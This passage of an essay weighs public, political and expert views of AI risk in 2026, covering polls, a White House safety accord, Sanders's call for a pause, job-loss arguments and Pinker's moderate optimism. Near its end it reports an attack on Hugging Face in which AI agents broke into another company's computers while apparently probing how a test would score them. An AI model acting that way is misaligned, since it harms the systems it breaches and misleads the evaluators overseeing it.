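Newer surveys suggest that opinion has become more negative, though they asked different questions. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a Politico poll that Giella reports, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People may mean anything from 1% to 50% by "moderate", so that answer can't be used directly to calculate the odds. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) reports a more favourable result from Data for Progress, in which about half of Americans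 had a positive view of AI. These results are compatible, because people can like a chatbot that helps them at work and still think AI is bad for society.

It is also unclear how much AI affected votes. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their decision, but other surveys found that few people ranked AI among the most important issues. People more readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it alone than rank it above the cost of living. Gallup found that 70% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, and HR NEWS attributes the opposition more to electricity bills than to fears about the technology.

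In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists, about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Many of these optimists might still be pessimists under Königs's definition.

Ahola-Launonen argues that audiences often accept optimism as the reasonable view before anyone has defended it. Officials and investors may have done so in 2025, but American voters in 2026 do not.

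### From the White House accord to Sanders's speech

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country would not put on the brakes. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

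An accord like this suits an optimist who trusts companies more than regulators. It is weakest on externalities, which are also a weak point in the free-market argument. An outside auditor could help if it published its findings.

Not all conservatives share the administration's view. *The Left Is Right About AI*, an article in The American Conservative by one of its editors, criticises a growing consensus on the right that fear of AI is foolish. It cites the attack on Hugging Face as proof that AI agents already behave unreliably.

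The sharpest challenge to the policy came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. Democrats will have a Senate majority from January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

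Sanders accepted that AI might develop safely without new laws, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* adds that he denied being a Luddite and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within decades. This is close to Königs's example of a technology with a 20% chance of causing extinction. Andreessen would answer that a pause also causes deaths, and Sanders's proverb does not help people weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction.

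Optimists have continued to argue back, most often about jobs. In May 2026 David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026). He thinks people who fear it are making an old mistake that economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. *Young people should be optimistic about AI* (Burgess, 2026) cites an estimate from The Economist that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. The net gain is roughly 0.5% of all jobs, and some of the new jobs are in skilled trades, where demand may fall once companies have built their data centres.

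Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) argues from history against Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. It says that people have issued such warnings about every major technology, and that none of these technologies has ever replaced all human labour. It also suggests that frightening predictions help to sell AI. This explanation fits Lin poorly, because he wants research to slow to a quarter of its present pace and thinks people should be angry with him.

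The historical argument is good evidence about machines that do some of the things people can do. Lin predicts machines that do all of them, and the history of horses may be a better guide to that case. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because engines could do nearly all their work for less money. Plenty of work remained, but it no longer paid to keep a horse for it. People are in a stronger position, since they can vote, own shares and learn new trades, and many customers may prefer to deal with a person. These are reasons to doubt Lin's forecast, but they go beyond technology's past record.

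Steven Pinker defends a more moderate optimism. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which leaves room to support careful engineering without expecting extinction. He had argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers normally make a technology safe as they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first claim better than the second, because the agents needed no desire for power to break into another company's computers, and their engineers had not made them safe. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.
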